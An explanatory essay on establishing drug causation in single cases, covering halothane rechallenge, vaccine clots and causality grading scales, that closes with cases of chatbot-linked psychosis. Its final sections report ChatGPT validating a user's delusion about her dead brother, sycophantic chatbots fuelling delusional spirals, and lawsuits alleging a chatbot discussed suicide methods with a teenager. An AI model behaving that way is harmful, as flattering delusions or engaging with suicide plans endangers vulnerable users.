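1. The drug is in the lesion. Some kidney stones consist mainly of a medicine the patient was taking. If the stone contains only a little of it, the drug may simply have settled on a stone that was already there.
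2. The place or pattern of the injury points to the drug. Chemotherapy that leaks out of a vein damages the tissue around the needle, and aspirin held in the mouth can ulcerate it.
3. A test reproduces the damage. To show that a drug makes skin react to light, doctors apply it to small patches of the patient's skin and expose some of them to ultraviolet. Patches without the drug, and patches kept in the dark, serve as controls.
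4. The patient has an infection from the product. Laboratory tests can show, for instance, that the mumps virus in a patient is the strain used in a vaccine.

A report of this kind shows directly that a drug injured a particular patient, which a relative risk can't do. It needs no background rate because the evidence links the drug to that patient's injury. However, the investigator must already know something about how the harm occurs, such as that a drug can crystallise in urine. Aronson and Hauben add that only formal studies can measure how often the reaction occurs.

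Thalidomide doesn't fit this scheme well. The pattern of injury was highly distinctive, but the drug acted about a month after conception, long before anyone could examine the baby. Brent also warns that even when a group of malformations suggests one drug, it may have other causes. For a single baby with phocomelia, the best evidence of the cause was still the mother's history and the rarity of the defect.

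### Five blood clots in Norway

In early 2021, five Norwegian health workers aged 32 to 54 developed severe blood clots 7 to 10 days after a first dose of AstraZeneca's Covid-19 vaccine. Three died. NEJM Journal Watch reports that 132,686 people in Norway had received the vaccine. Clots are common enough that some would be expected in a group that size, but these patients had an unusual combination of clots and low counts of platelets, the blood cells that help form clots.

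Doctors knew that combination from a rare reaction to heparin, a drug that prevents clotting. In that reaction, antibodies against the protein platelet factor 4 (PF4) activate platelets. All five Norwegians had high levels of these antibodies, although none had received heparin. *Thrombosis and Thrombocytopenia after ChAdOx1 nCoV-19 Vaccination* (2021) therefore proposed that the vaccine had caused a new variant of the reaction.

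The laboratory finding helped because it distinguished these patients from people with ordinary clots. *Arterial events, venous thromboembolism, thrombocytopenia, and bleeding after vaccination with Oxford-AstraZeneca ChAdOx1-S*, a summary from the European Academy of Neurology, covers 281,264 vaccinated people in Denmark and Norway. They had 59 venous clots of all kinds, where national rates predicted 30. That is a rate ratio (RR) of 1.97, so the formula (RR − 1)/RR gives a probability of at least 49% that the vaccine caused a given clot. For clots in the veins that drain the brain, the ratio was 20.25, which implies about seven cases where 0.35 were expected, and a probability of at least 95%. The Norwegian figures probably include some of the patients whose cases first raised the alarm, so this was not a fully independent test.

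A distinctive marker is useful only if it is rare in healthy people. *High Prevalence of Anti-PF4 Antibodies Following ChAdOx1 nCov-19 (AZD1222) Vaccination* reports that 29 of 43 vaccinated people without clots had antibodies to PF4, but at low levels and without platelet activation. In EAN's *Thrombotic Thrombocytopenia after ChAdOx1 nCov-19 Vaccination*, all 28 patients who tested positive for the antibodies also tested positive for platelet activation. An investigator who checked only for antibodies would have found the supposed marker of the disease in most of the healthy recipients.

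In 2021 nobody knew why a vaccine would provoke these antibodies. *Adenoviral Inciting Antigen and Somatic Hypermutation in VITT* (2026) showed that, in people with certain gene variants, a single mutation can redirect antibodies from a protein of the vaccine's modified adenovirus to PF4. Doctors had already recognised the disease and attributed it to the vaccine knowing only the last part of this mechanism, the antibodies and their effect on platelets.

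### What the withdrawal of a drug proves

Authorities and companies have often acted on case reports. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, looked for the best evidence available before each product's first withdrawal. For 330 of the 462 products (71%), that evidence fell in a category that included both case reports and case-control studies. The share was 85% for products launched in the 1950s and 35% for those launched from 2000 to 2008, though the later group had only 26 products.

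These figures show what decision-makers relied on but not how often they were right. The review did not check whether later studies confirmed each suspicion, and it left out drugs that stayed on sale despite similar reports. Countries also disagreed about the evidence, since 179 of the products were withdrawn in only one country and only 43 were withdrawn worldwide.

A withdrawal shows that someone judged the drug no longer worth selling. If the harm would be grave and patients would lose little, that judgement may be sound even when the drug probably does not cause the harm. Bendectin was the kind of drug that Hill thought slight evidence might justify restricting, but patients did lose something. Kutcher and colleagues found that American women's rate of hospitalisation for nausea and vomiting in pregnancy doubled when Bendectin's use ended.

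## Halothane hepatitis and the test of giving a drug again

Halothane, an inhaled anaesthetic, came into use in England in 1956 and in the United States in 1958. Anaesthetists valued it because it was potent and, unlike ether, did not catch fire. Then some patients died days or weeks after an operation from massive hepatic necrosis, in which much of the liver dies. Bunker recounts in *Introduction* that the manufacturer issued a warning in May 1963, after 12 new deaths. Perhaps 10 million people had received the drug by then. In June a committee of American doctors and statisticians began the National Halothane Study to find out whether halothane was to blame.

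### A comparison of 856,500 anaesthetics

The planners first considered a randomised trial. Forrest, Brown and Bellville write in *Approaches to the Study* that a trial would have needed an enormous number of patients to detect so small a risk, and that searching old records would cost about a third as much. The planners chose records from 1959 to 1962, before publicity could influence which anaesthetic doctors picked.

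Thirty-four hospitals counted their general anaesthetics and listed everyone who died in hospital within six weeks of one. Where the records suggested massive necrosis, the hospitals sent liver tissue to six pathologists, who graded the damage without knowing which anaesthetic the patient had received. The study's summary appeared in 1966, and Vandam (1988), in *Controversies in Anesthesia*, reprints it. The pathologists confirmed 82 cases:

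| Anaesthetic | Times given | Fatal massive necrosis | Cases per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halothane | 254,900 | 26 | 1.02 |
| Nitrous oxide with a barbiturate | 218,200 | 15 | 0.69 |
| Cyclopropane | 147,400 | 25 | 1.70 |
| Ether | 102,000 | 5 | 0.49 |
| Other | 134,000 | 11 | 0.82 |
| All | 856,500 | 82 | 0.96 |

Halothane's rate of fatal liver necrosis was close to the average. Cyclopropane's was higher, probably because anaesthetists favoured it for patients in shock, which can itself destroy the liver. The death rate from all causes was also reassuring, at 1.87% after halothane and 1.93% overall. This result mattered more for a hospital choosing an anaesthetic, because liver necrosis caused very few of the 16,840 deaths.

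The study could still have missed a rare reaction. Suppose halothane killed seven of the 254,900 patients, or about 1 in 36,000. Those deaths would have raised the expected number of cases from about 24 to 31, but when 24 cases are expected, chance alone produces 31 or more about one time in ten. Shock, infection and earlier liver disease caused so many of the cases that a few more would have been hard to detect.

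To find such extra cases, four doctors on the subcommittee read summaries of the 82 cases with the anaesthetic deleted. For nine of the deaths, at least three of the four doctors could find no explanation, and seven of those nine patients had received halothane. Halothane accounted for 30% of all the anaesthetics, so seven or more of the nine would have received it by chance only about 0.4% of the time.

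That calculation is misleading because people already knew of six of the seven cases before the study began, and the hospitals where they had occurred joined at least partly because of them. Without those six, one of the three remaining unexplained deaths followed halothane, which is about what chance predicts. It was also unclear how many cases the study had missed, because 40% of the patients who died had no full post-mortem examination. Doctors who already suspected halothane may have been more likely to ask for one.

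Among patients who had halothane at two or more operations within about two months, there were 10 cases of massive necrosis, compared with an expected 4.2. The known cases could also account for some of this excess. The subcommittee concluded that it could not rule out a reaction to halothane, but that any such reaction must be rare.

### An anaesthetist who relapsed at work

Gerald Klatskin, a liver specialist, had served on the subcommittee. In 1969 he and Daniel Kimberg described an anaesthetist with asthma and hay fever whose hepatitis, or inflammation of the liver, returned each time he went back to work, where he breathed traces of the gases he gave to patients. He also developed cirrhosis, or scarring of the liver.

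Klatskin and Kimberg then had him breathe 0.1 to 0.2% halothane in oxygen for five minutes, and he had a relapse identical to the earlier ones. That concentration is about a tenth of the 1 to 2% that S. H. Ngai, in the chapter after Bunker's, gives for keeping a patient anaesthetised during surgery.

The test avoided many of the other possible causes of liver damage that had complicated the national study. A surgical patient with a failing liver might also have had shock or a severe infection, or been given several other drugs. The anaesthetist had not had surgery, and doctors could compare his condition before and after a brief exposure at a known time.

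### Stopping the drug and starting it again

The reasoning has three steps:

1. Challenge. The patient takes the drug and then falls ill. This is an ordinary case report, and the illness may be a coincidence. (Doctors also use "challenge" for any deliberate test exposure, including the anaesthetist's five minutes.)
2. Dechallenge. The patient stops taking the drug, and doctors see whether the illness goes away. Engineers do much the same when they undo a software update.
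3. Rechallenge. Once the patient has recovered, he takes the drug again with everything else unchanged, and doctors see whether the illness returns.

Recovery after stopping a drug (dechallenge) is often weak evidence that the drug caused the illness, because many illnesses go away without treatment and patients tend to stop several drugs at once. *Correlation versus Causation?* examined 226 reports of liver and bile-duct trouble in people taking the painkiller flupirtine. In 59 of them, nobody had recorded what else the patient was taking. At least 32 of these patients improved after stopping flupirtine, but they may have stopped other painkillers at the same time.

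In a surgical patient, doctors can learn almost nothing about halothane from dechallenge, which means stopping a drug to see whether the patient improves. The exposure ends with the operation, and *Insights into medication-induced liver injury* reports that jaundice appears 2 to 14 days afterwards. The anaesthetist breathed halothane day after day, so dechallenge was possible for him.

Doctors who rechallenge a patient need a rule for what counts as a relapse, preferably set beforehand. *Rechallenge after anti-tuberculosis drug-induced liver injury in a high HIV prevalence cohort* required a doubling of the blood level of either bilirubin or ALT, an enzyme that damaged liver cells release. A panel then judged whether the drug or something else had caused the rise. Blood measurements also protect against false positives from patients who know what they are taking and expect to feel ill.

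### What three relapses are worth

Suppose a patient returns to work three times and relapses within a week each time. If halothane is harmless to him, assume he has a 0.1 probability of relapsing in any given week. If he is sensitive to it, assume each exposure brings on a relapse with probability 0.9. The likelihood ratio in favour of halothane as the cause is then

(0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) ÷ (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) = 0.729 ÷ 0.001 = 729

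A doctor multiplies this figure by the odds she would have given beforehand that halothane was the cause. If she had thought the chance was 1%, the odds rise from 1 to 99 to 729 to 99, a probability of 88%. If she had thought the chance was 50%, the probability rises to 99.9%.

Weeks away from work are also evidence. A man who relapses spontaneously in 10% of weeks has only a 35% chance of going ten weeks without a relapse (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35). If only halothane makes him ill, he is certain to stay well for ten weeks away from it. Ten weeks away without a relapse therefore multiply the odds that halothane is the cause by a further 1/0.35, or nearly 3. A return to work without a relapse lowers the odds, with a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.9, and cancels one of the three relapses. The doctor has to include every return and every week away, because a history that records only the relapses at work will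 make almost any job look dangerous.

### When the relapses share another cause

Multiplying the three probabilities assumes that, if halothane is harmless, each relapse is a separate coincidence. But an anaesthetist who returns to work is also exposed again to other anaesthetics, patients' infections and long hours. If one of these causes his hepatitis, it will probably do so every time he returns.

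Suppose that, if halothane is harmless, there is a 10% chance that something else at work triggers relapses just as reliably. The probability of three relapses without any effect of halothane is then

0.1 × 0.9³ + 0.9 × 0.1³ = 0.0738

and the likelihood ratio falls from 729 to 0.729/0.0738, or about 10. The doctor who began at 1% would now be at 9% instead of 88%. More returns to work would hardly help her. However many relapses followed, the likelihood ratio could never exceed 10, because every return would bring back both suspects together.

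Deliberate exposure separates halothane from the other possible causes at work. If the patient breathes halothane away from everything else at work and relapses a fourth time, the likelihood ratio rises to about 89 and the probability to 47%. That one relapse under controlled conditions raises the probability more than any number of further relapses at work would.

Even when a drug is given again under controlled conditions, an impurity in it could cause the reaction. Commercial halothane once contained traces of a by-product, dichlorohexafluorobutene, that was poisonous to animals. The manufacturer had largely removed it by 1965, but cases of hepatitis continued to appear, so the impurity is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

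### The argument that any stress would do

According to a rival explanation published in 1977, the patients to whom doctors had given halothane again as a test already had chronic hepatitis, which flares up under any stress. If so, returning to work or undergoing a medical test might cause a relapse even without halothane. The anaesthetist's cirrhosis fits this explanation, since chronic hepatitis often scars the liver, but repeated attacks caused by halothane could have scarred it too.

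The small exposure is one reason to doubt the rival explanation. Five minutes of dilute gas is a mild stress compared with the infections and bad nights anyone has in a year, so if any stress could cause a relapse, relapses should have been common away from halothane too. Among other operating-theatre staff with liver damage, enzyme levels returned to normal within about four weeks of avoiding the gas, which would be surprising if they had a chronic disease.

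Antibodies provided stronger evidence. *Hepatic Damage After Exposure to Halothane in Medical Personnel* (Neuberger, Vergani and colleagues, 1981) describes two surgeons whose livers were damaged after they breathed small amounts of halothane at work. Both had an antibody that reacted only with liver-cell membranes that halothane had altered. Doctors had previously found this antibody only in patients with severe liver necrosis after halothane, and never in any other liver disease. Stress acting on ordinary chronic hepatitis would not explain the antibody.

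The antibody also supplied part of a mechanism. The liver turns some halothane into a reactive compound, trifluoroacetyl chloride, which attaches to liver proteins. The immune system then appears to attack the altered proteins as foreign. *Idiosyncratic Drug-Induced Liver Injury* adds that isoflurane, a related anaesthetic, produces the same compound in smaller amounts and carries a lower risk. The antibodies' presence does not prove that they cause the damage, since a dying liver might trigger them. *Chemical- and Drug-Induced Allergic, Inflammatory, and Autoimmune Diseases Via Haptenation* (2023) still describes the exact mechanism as unknown.

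Klatskin and Kimberg had made a strong case against halothane more than a decade before the surgeons' antibodies were discovered. Their test concerned singular causation, but if halothane caused one man's relapse, then it can cause hepatitis. One man's relapses can't show how often it does. In 1977 the CDC still said that the extent of liver damage among workers who regularly breathed low concentrations of halothane was unknown.

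### When a second exposure is a different experiment

Rechallenge works best when the patient returns to the state he was in before the first exposure. An immune reaction can prevent this, because the first exposure may sensitise him, meaning that it primes his immune system to react to the next. More than 80% of cases of halothane hepatitis follow more than one exposure, according to *Idiosyncratic Drug-Induced Liver Injury*. *Insights into medication-induced liver injury* puts the risk of severe liver damage at about 1 in 15,000 after a first exposure and 1 in 1,000 after repeated ones. An uneventful first operation therefore does not show that a second will be safe. Sensitisation may also explain how a trace of halothane could harm the anaesthetist when most patients tolerate a full dose.

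Reactions can also fade. Some cancer drugs that stimulate the immune system inflame the liver. *Navigating liver toxicity in the age of novel oncological agents* describes 23 patients who resumed treatment after severe liver injury, and only 34.8% relapsed. In another group of 12, none did. If a drug that has harmed a patient does so again only 35% of the time, and the illness never returns by itself, an uneventful rechallenge has a likelihood ratio of 0.65 for the drug being the cause. A doctor who was 90% sure the drug was responsible should still be about 85% sure.

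Sometimes the second exposure is to a different treatment. *Incidence, risk factors and outcomes of checkpoint inhibitor-induced liver injury* reports that only 3 of 37 retreated cancer patients met the criteria for a recurrence, but 31 had first fallen ill on a combination of drugs and 36 received a single drug the second time.

Published rechallenges can exaggerate the risk as well. In the flupirtine reports, liver trouble returned or worsened in 13 of the 14 patients whose outcome was known. Most had started taking the drug again without medical supervision, and people who did so without trouble had little reason to report it.

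### Whether doctors should try it

Doctors cannot rechallenge a patient who has died of liver necrosis or a baby born with short limbs. When the harm is reversible, they still have to weigh the value of knowing whether the drug was the cause against the chance that the next attack will be worse. *Correlation versus Causation?* would allow rechallenge only when the patient needs the drug for a serious disease and has no alternative. Tuberculosis patients sometimes meet that test, but patients with back pain rarely do, because they can usually take another painkiller.

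Usable rechallenges are therefore rare. *Atorvastatin‐Associated Liver Injury* began with 1,365 cases of liver injury in people taking the cholesterol drug atorvastatin, and only 26 met its criteria for studying what happened when patients took a statin again.

Doctors can usually protect the patient without settling the cause. The National Halothane Study's subcommittee advised against giving halothane again to anyone who had developed unexplained fever and jaundice after it, on the ordinary medical principle that doctors should not repeat a treatment that was followed by harm. That advice is easy to follow when another anaesthetic will do. It was harder for a patient who was an anaesthetist, since avoiding halothane could mean giving up his work. Neuberger and colleagues hoped that a blood test for the antibody would spare such patients a deliberate exposure to halothane.

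## Grading single cases of suspected harm, from drugs to chatbots

Few reports of suspected side effects contain anything as informative as the anaesthetist's five minutes of halothane. In *Large Language Models for World Health Organization–Uppsala Monitoring Centre Drug–Adverse Event Causality*, Ha, Kim and colleagues (2026) found evidence of a positive rechallenge in only 6,228 (0.4%) of the 1,484,350 cases in the US Food and Drug Administration's database for 2024. Drug-safety centres must also judge the other 99.6%, which they do by grading how strongly each report suggests that the drug was the cause.

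### The WHO-UMC grades

One of the most widely used systems comes from the World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden, and is known as WHO-UMC. The grader considers the timing, other possible explanations, what happened when the patient stopped the drug, and what happened if the patient took it again. Puliyel and Naik (2018), in *Revised World Health Organization (WHO)’s causality assessment of adverse events following immunization*, reprint the criteria, which for the four main grades come to this:

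| Grade | Timing | Disease or other drugs | Stopping the drug | Taking it again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | Plausible | Cannot explain the event | Plausible response | Satisfactory, if necessary |
| Probable | Reasonable | Unlikely to explain it | Reasonable response | Not required |
| Possible | Reasonable | Could also explain it | Information may be missing or unclear | – |
| Unlikely | Makes a link improbable | Offer plausible explanations | – | – |

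"Certain" also requires a specific, objective disorder or a recognised effect of the drug. Two further categories cover cases that the grader cannot place. A case is "conditional" if she needs more data or is still examining additional data, and "unassessable" if the information is insufficient or contradictory and nobody can improve it.

The system deliberately leaves a lot to judgement. The criteria do not define when a rechallenge is "necessary". Medsafe, New Zealand's regulator, expects one only where it was appropriate, according to its *Adverse Reaction Reporting*, while Ha and colleagues required a positive rechallenge for "certain". Most graders would probably call the anaesthetist's hepatitis "certain", but a grader who thought that chronic hepatitis could also explain his relapses would have to call it "possible".

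### Ten questions and a flowchart

In 1981 Naranjo and colleagues published a scale that replaces this overall judgement with the sum of the scores for ten questions. *Development and Inter-Rater Reliability of the Liverpool Adverse Drug Reaction Causality Assessment* (Gallagher, Kirkham and colleagues, 2011) lists the questions. An answer of "Don't know" always scores 0.

| Question | Yes | No |
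|---|---|---|
| 1. Are there conclusive earlier reports of this reaction? | +1 | 0 |
| 2. Did the event come after the drug? | +2 | −1 |
| 3. Did it improve when the patient stopped the drug or received a specific antidote? | +1 | 0 |
| 4. Did it return when the patient took the drug again? | +2 | −1 |
| 5. Could something else have caused it alone? | −1 | +2 |
| 6. Did it return when the patient took a placebo? | −1 | +1 |
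| 7. Was there a toxic concentration of the drug in the blood or another fluid? | +1 | 0 |
| 8. Was it worse at a higher dose or milder at a lower one? | +1 | 0 |
| 9. Had the patient reacted similarly to the same or a similar drug before? | +1 | 0 |
| 10. Did objective evidence confirm the event? | +1 | 0 |

A total of 9 or more means "definite", 5 to 8 "probable", 1 to 4 "possible", and 0 or less "doubtful". Gallagher and colleagues complain that nobody has justified the weights or the cut-offs.

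A reaction scores 7, which is only "probable", if it is well known (1 point), began after the patient took the drug (2), has no other explanation (2), shows up in a blood test (1) and clears when the drug is stopped (1). Newly discovered reactions score lower. A grader assessing one of McBride's babies in 1961 could have given 2 points for timing and 1 for the visible defect. The total would have stayed at 3, or "possible", because there were no earlier reports, no recovery and no rechallenge, and the grader would not have known whether anything else could cause such a defect.

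Gallagher and six colleagues in Liverpool had the same problem with children's drug reactions. They all considered some cases definite, such as a fever with a low white-cell count that returned with repeated chemotherapy, but the scale gave them a lower grade. So they modified the questions and arranged them in a flowchart, where each answer leads to another question or to a grade. In an early draft, 85% of gradings were "definite" because a case could receive that grade without a rechallenge or an earlier reaction to the same drug, so they revised it.

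Seven graders assessed the same 40 cases with the Naranjo scale and with the finished flowchart, giving 280 gradings for each method. They graded 8 as "definite" with the Naranjo scale and 125 with the flowchart, so "definite" evidently does not have a fixed meaning across methods.

### Four raters in Cape Town

The Liverpool team also found that graders agreed with one another slightly more often when they used the flowchart. Mouton, Mehta and colleagues (2017), in *Interrater agreement of two adverse drug reaction causality assessment methods*, checked this at the University of Cape Town. They took 48 pairs of a drug and a suspected reaction from a survey of hospital admissions, with each pair from a different patient. Four raters (a hospital physician, a clinical pharmacologist and two clinical pharmacists) worked from the same case summaries and could not discuss them.

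Two randomly chosen raters graded each pair with WHO-UMC, and the other two used the Liverpool flowchart. No rater graded the same case twice, so none could be influenced by an earlier answer.

| | WHO-UMC | Liverpool |
|---|---|---|
| Same grade from both raters | 34 of 48 | 22 of 48 |
| Extreme disagreement | 3 of 48 | 7 of 48 |
| Kappa (95% confidence interval) | 0.61 (0.43–0.80) | 0.27 (0.07–0.46) |

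Extreme disagreement means that the grades were at least two steps apart, or that only one rater thought the case could be graded.

Kappa corrects for the agreement that raters would reach by luck. With WHO-UMC the raters gave 96 grades, of which 8 were "definite" (their term for "certain"), 11 "probable", 30 "possible", 34 "unlikely" and 13 "unassessable". If they had dealt out grades at random in those proportions, two raters would have matched about a quarter of the time:

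chance agreement = (8² + 11² + 30² + 34² + 13²)/96² ≈ 0.26

They actually matched in 34 of 48 cases, or 0.71. Kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that they filled:

kappa = (0.71 − 0.26)/(1 − 0.26) ≈ 0.61

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On the scale Gallagher and colleagues use, 0.61 is barely "good" and 0.27 is "fair". They had themselves reached 0.60 with the flowchart on 40 new cases.

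The Cape Town raters had marked their paths through the flowchart, so the researchers could see where they disagreed. The main source of disagreement was the question about other causes. The physician and the pharmacologist had about five times the pharmacists' odds of rating another cause as improbable. Raters who thought another cause likely or were unsure had to answer a further question, and one pharmacist gave seven of the nine "yes" answers to it. The flowchart also left the raters unsure how to proceed if the patient had died, had stayed on the drug, or had taken two suspect drugs. All four felt that it pushed them towards "probable" when they thought a case was definite.

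The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the Liverpool flowchart, since all four raters were used to making overall judgements and had only ten practice cases with it. Still, the result suggests that explicit rules don't necessarily make experts agree, because experts can disagree about how to answer a fixed set of questions.

Even perfect agreement would not show that the grades were right, because nobody knows in how many of the 48 cases the drug caused the harm. In Heckmann, Papoutsi and colleagues (2026), *Biomedical Large Language Models and Prompt Engineering for Causality Assessment*, a pharmacist and a doctor gave identical answers to every question on 150 reports, which shows only that they read reports in the same way. Two doctors who were both convinced that Bendectin caused limb defects would also have agreed, whether or not it did.

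### Language models as graders

The FDA received more than two million reports in 2025, and several groups have tried using language models to grade such reports. Ha and colleagues gave 337 drug-event pairs to versions of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5. The best version matched the majority view of three experts 80% of the time, with a kappa of 0.64. The experts agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.76, after practising on other cases and discussing their differences.

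Most errors involved the middle of the scale. When the experts graded a case "possible", the best model gave the same grade only 28% of the time and otherwise mostly gave "unlikely" or "probable". Its grades hardly changed over five runs (kappa 0.92), so rerunning it would not have exposed these errors.

Heckmann and colleagues tested smaller models trained on medical text. The best one matched the experts' final Naranjo grade in 63% of reports. When a report left out information, the experts often answered "unknown", while the models tended to give a confident answer.

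Lopez, Boccia and Sessa (2026), in *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance*, split the evidence gathering among four AI agents, and a person then scored the evidence. The final grades matched the experts' for 79.4% of 1,562 pairs, with a kappa of 0.59. These figures probably overstate the system's performance, because the junior assessor who scored its evidence had also done the first round of the expert grading.

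Their results also show why raw agreement can mislead. The two sets of scores agreed for 96.8% of the 1,562 pairs on each of two questions, timing and objective evidence. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.92 for objective evidence but only 0.49 for timing. Reports so rarely gave treatment dates that nearly every timing score was zero, and chance alone would have produced about 94% agreement. Missing facts limit human graders too. The experts called 867 of the pairs "doubtful", 685 "possible", 10 "probable" and none "definite".

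### A psychosis that came back

Graders can ask the same questions about an exposure that isn't a drug. Since 2025, psychiatrists have described patients who became psychotic (lost touch with reality) during heavy use of AI chatbots. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes Ms. A, a 26-year-old medical professional with depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder but no history of psychosis.

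Ms. A began using ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, after what she called a "36-hour sleep deficit" on call. She asked whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself, and she spent another sleepless night pressing ChatGPT to "unlock" him. It responded that it could not replace her brother, but also that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging. Later it wrote, "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something." Hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, convinced that she could communicate with her brother. She recovered and went home after seven days. The delusions returned three months later, after she had resumed using ChatGPT.

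Told this way, her history sounds like the anaesthetist's, with an exposure, a recovery and a relapse on re-exposure. But several other things changed along with the chatbot:

| | First episode | Recovery in hospital | Relapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Intensive use (GPT-4o) | Not recorded | Extensive use (GPT-5) |
| Sleep | Severe loss | Sedative at night as needed | Short of sleep after air travel |
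| Methylphenidate, a stimulant | Taking it | Stopped | Restarted |
| Venlafaxine, an antidepressant | Taking it | Tapered | Restarted |
| Antipsychotic drug | None | Started | Stopped |

Under the WHO-UMC criteria, the case is "possible". The timing is reasonable, but the psychosis could also have come from lost sleep, a stimulant or an emerging bipolar disorder, which her doctors wanted to rule out. Her recovery is weak evidence about the chatbot's role, since she was also taking an antipsychotic and was no longer taking the stimulant.

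On the Naranjo scale, a strict grader would give 2 points for timing and 1 for doctors' observations, which count as objective evidence, then subtract 1 for other possible causes. The total of 2 again rates the case "possible". A generous grader who took the recovery and relapse at face value would add 1 point for the recovery and 2 for the relapse, raising the total to 5 and the rating to "probable". These extra points are allowed because question 4 covers only whether the reaction came back, not whether anything else had changed. Methylphenidate would also score at least 5 with generous grading, since she stopped and restarted it too.

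The relapse is even weaker evidence than the table suggests. Ms. A found GPT-5 "much harder to manipulate" than GPT-4o, and her second set of delusions arose largely without GPT-5's encouragement. Pierre and colleagues say this supports the view that the chatbot's role was "more coincidental than causal". Their best evidence for a causal role comes from the first episode, when the chat logs show ChatGPT validating her belief as it grew, a record of a kind that a drug doesn't leave. But the logs also show that she was already short of sleep when she brought the idea of a digital brother to the chatbot, so they are better evidence that ChatGPT reinforced the delusion than that it started the psychosis.

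In López González's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, Karthik Sarma, one of the psychiatrists who reported the case, says heavy chatbot use may be a symptom of the illness, may trigger it in someone who would otherwise have stayed well, or may worsen an illness that would have developed anyway. He illustrates the first possibility with a patient who takes a lot of showers when becoming manic, though the showers do not cause the mania. Sarma's group and Stanford University plan to compare patients' chat logs with their medical records. Dated logs could at least show whether strange beliefs appeared before or after the chatbot began to endorse them.

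Other published cases have similar problems. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man with drug-induced mania, which the chatbot appeared to reinforce.

### How often it happens

To rate a case higher than "possible", investigators would need to know whether psychosis is more common among chatbot users than among similar non-users. Nobody has published that comparison. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of users in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) calculates that, with 800 million weekly users, these rates amount to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

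These figures count people who show signs of illness, whatever made them ill. They are also uncertain, because OpenAI accepts some false alarms to catch more real cases. A detector that wrongly flagged one healthy user in 1,000 would produce false alarms for about 0.1% of users, which is more than the entire 0.07%.

Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the records of 215,712 people who received mental health care at a Tennessee medical centre. In the raters' judgement, chatbot use had worsened psychosis in 28 of them (0.013%). They say this converges with OpenAI's estimate, but their figure is a share of patients over more than three years, while OpenAI's is a share of users in one week. Their figure also misses anyone whose clinician didn't record the chatbot use.

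Of those 28 patients, 17 were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of 17 psychotic patients whose chatbot use seemed harmless. This difference would be expected if chatbots can set off psychosis, but also if clinicians ask more about recent habits when someone falls ill for the first time. The raters thought the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 of the 28 and brought on new ones in a previously healthy person in only 3.

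Larger collections of cases have no denominator. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyses 185 accounts from users, relatives and others who answered a survey about harm. Of these, 55% involved delusions and only 5.9% mentioned an earlier psychosis. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) cites almost 300 cases gathered by the Human Line Project, and at least 14 deaths that people have linked to such episodes.

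As with Bendectin, many such cases would occur by coincidence alone. If 20 in every 100,000 people developed psychosis each year regardless of chatbots, 800 million users would include 160,000 new cases a year. Psychosis may also lead people to use chatbots. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* notes that people in a first episode often look up their strange perceptions online, and that chatbots can replace search engines. According to a survey cited in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), 24% of American adults have used chatbots for mental health.

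A huge user base can also hide a real effect. Suppose chatbots raised the yearly rate of psychosis from 20 to 21 cases per 100,000 users. Among 800 million users, that would be 8,000 extra cases a year, but the relative risk (RR) would be only 1.05. Few studies could detect it, and by the formula (RR − 1)/RR, the probability that a chatbot caused any particular user's psychosis would be at least about 5%.

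### What the families and the company argue

In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who had killed himself sued OpenAI. According to PBS's *What to know about AI psychosis and the effect of AI chatbots*, they allege that he told ChatGPT he was thinking of suicide and that it then discussed methods with him. Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues report that seven more suits followed that November, alleging that ChatGPT had caused psychosis, emotional dependency and suicide.

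OpenAI says that distress exists in every society, so a growing user base will include people in crisis, and that such conversations are extremely rare. It says it trains its models to direct people to helplines, and that an update in October 2025 cut undesirable responses by 65% to 80%. On more than 1,000 difficult mental-health conversations, the updated GPT-5 met the company's standards 92% of the time, compared with 27% for the previous version. A plaintiff could fairly ask why the earlier version was on sale. OpenAI says it chose these conversations because they were likely to go wrong, so the failure rates do not reflect ordinary use.

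These arguments partly address different questions. The size of the user base explains why there would be many tragedies among users even if chatbots were harmless, but it doesn't excuse what a chatbot wrote to one boy. A transcript can show that a reply was dangerous, but not what he would have done without it. A grader could not settle this either, because after a death there is no recovery to observe and no rechallenge, and if the person was already suicidal, that is another possible explanation. On a strict reading of the WHO-UMC criteria, the grade would be "possible" however bad the transcript was.

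### What "probable" means

A Naranjo grade of "probable" is not a calculated probability, so it does not necessarily meet the civil courts' standard of "more likely than not". For example, a patient might develop Guillain-Barré syndrome three weeks after a seasonal flu vaccination, with nerve tests confirming the diagnosis and doctors finding no infection or other cause. The case would score 2 points for timing, 2 for the lack of another cause and 1 for the tests, and the total of 5 is graded "probable". Yet the relative incidence of 1.52 shows only a probability of at least 34% that the vaccine was responsible. The lack of another cause earns two points even though the syndrome also occurs in unvaccinated people for reasons nobody can identify.

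"Possible" can be just as misleading by understating a cause's role. The man who smoked and worked with asbestos would get "possible" for each exposure, because the other could also explain his cancer. Yet the probability of having contributed was at least 90% for smoking and at least 80% for asbestos. WHO-UMC lowers the grade of a suspected cause when there is another explanation, even if the two caused the harm together. Ms. A may have needed both the sleepless nights and the chatbot to become ill.

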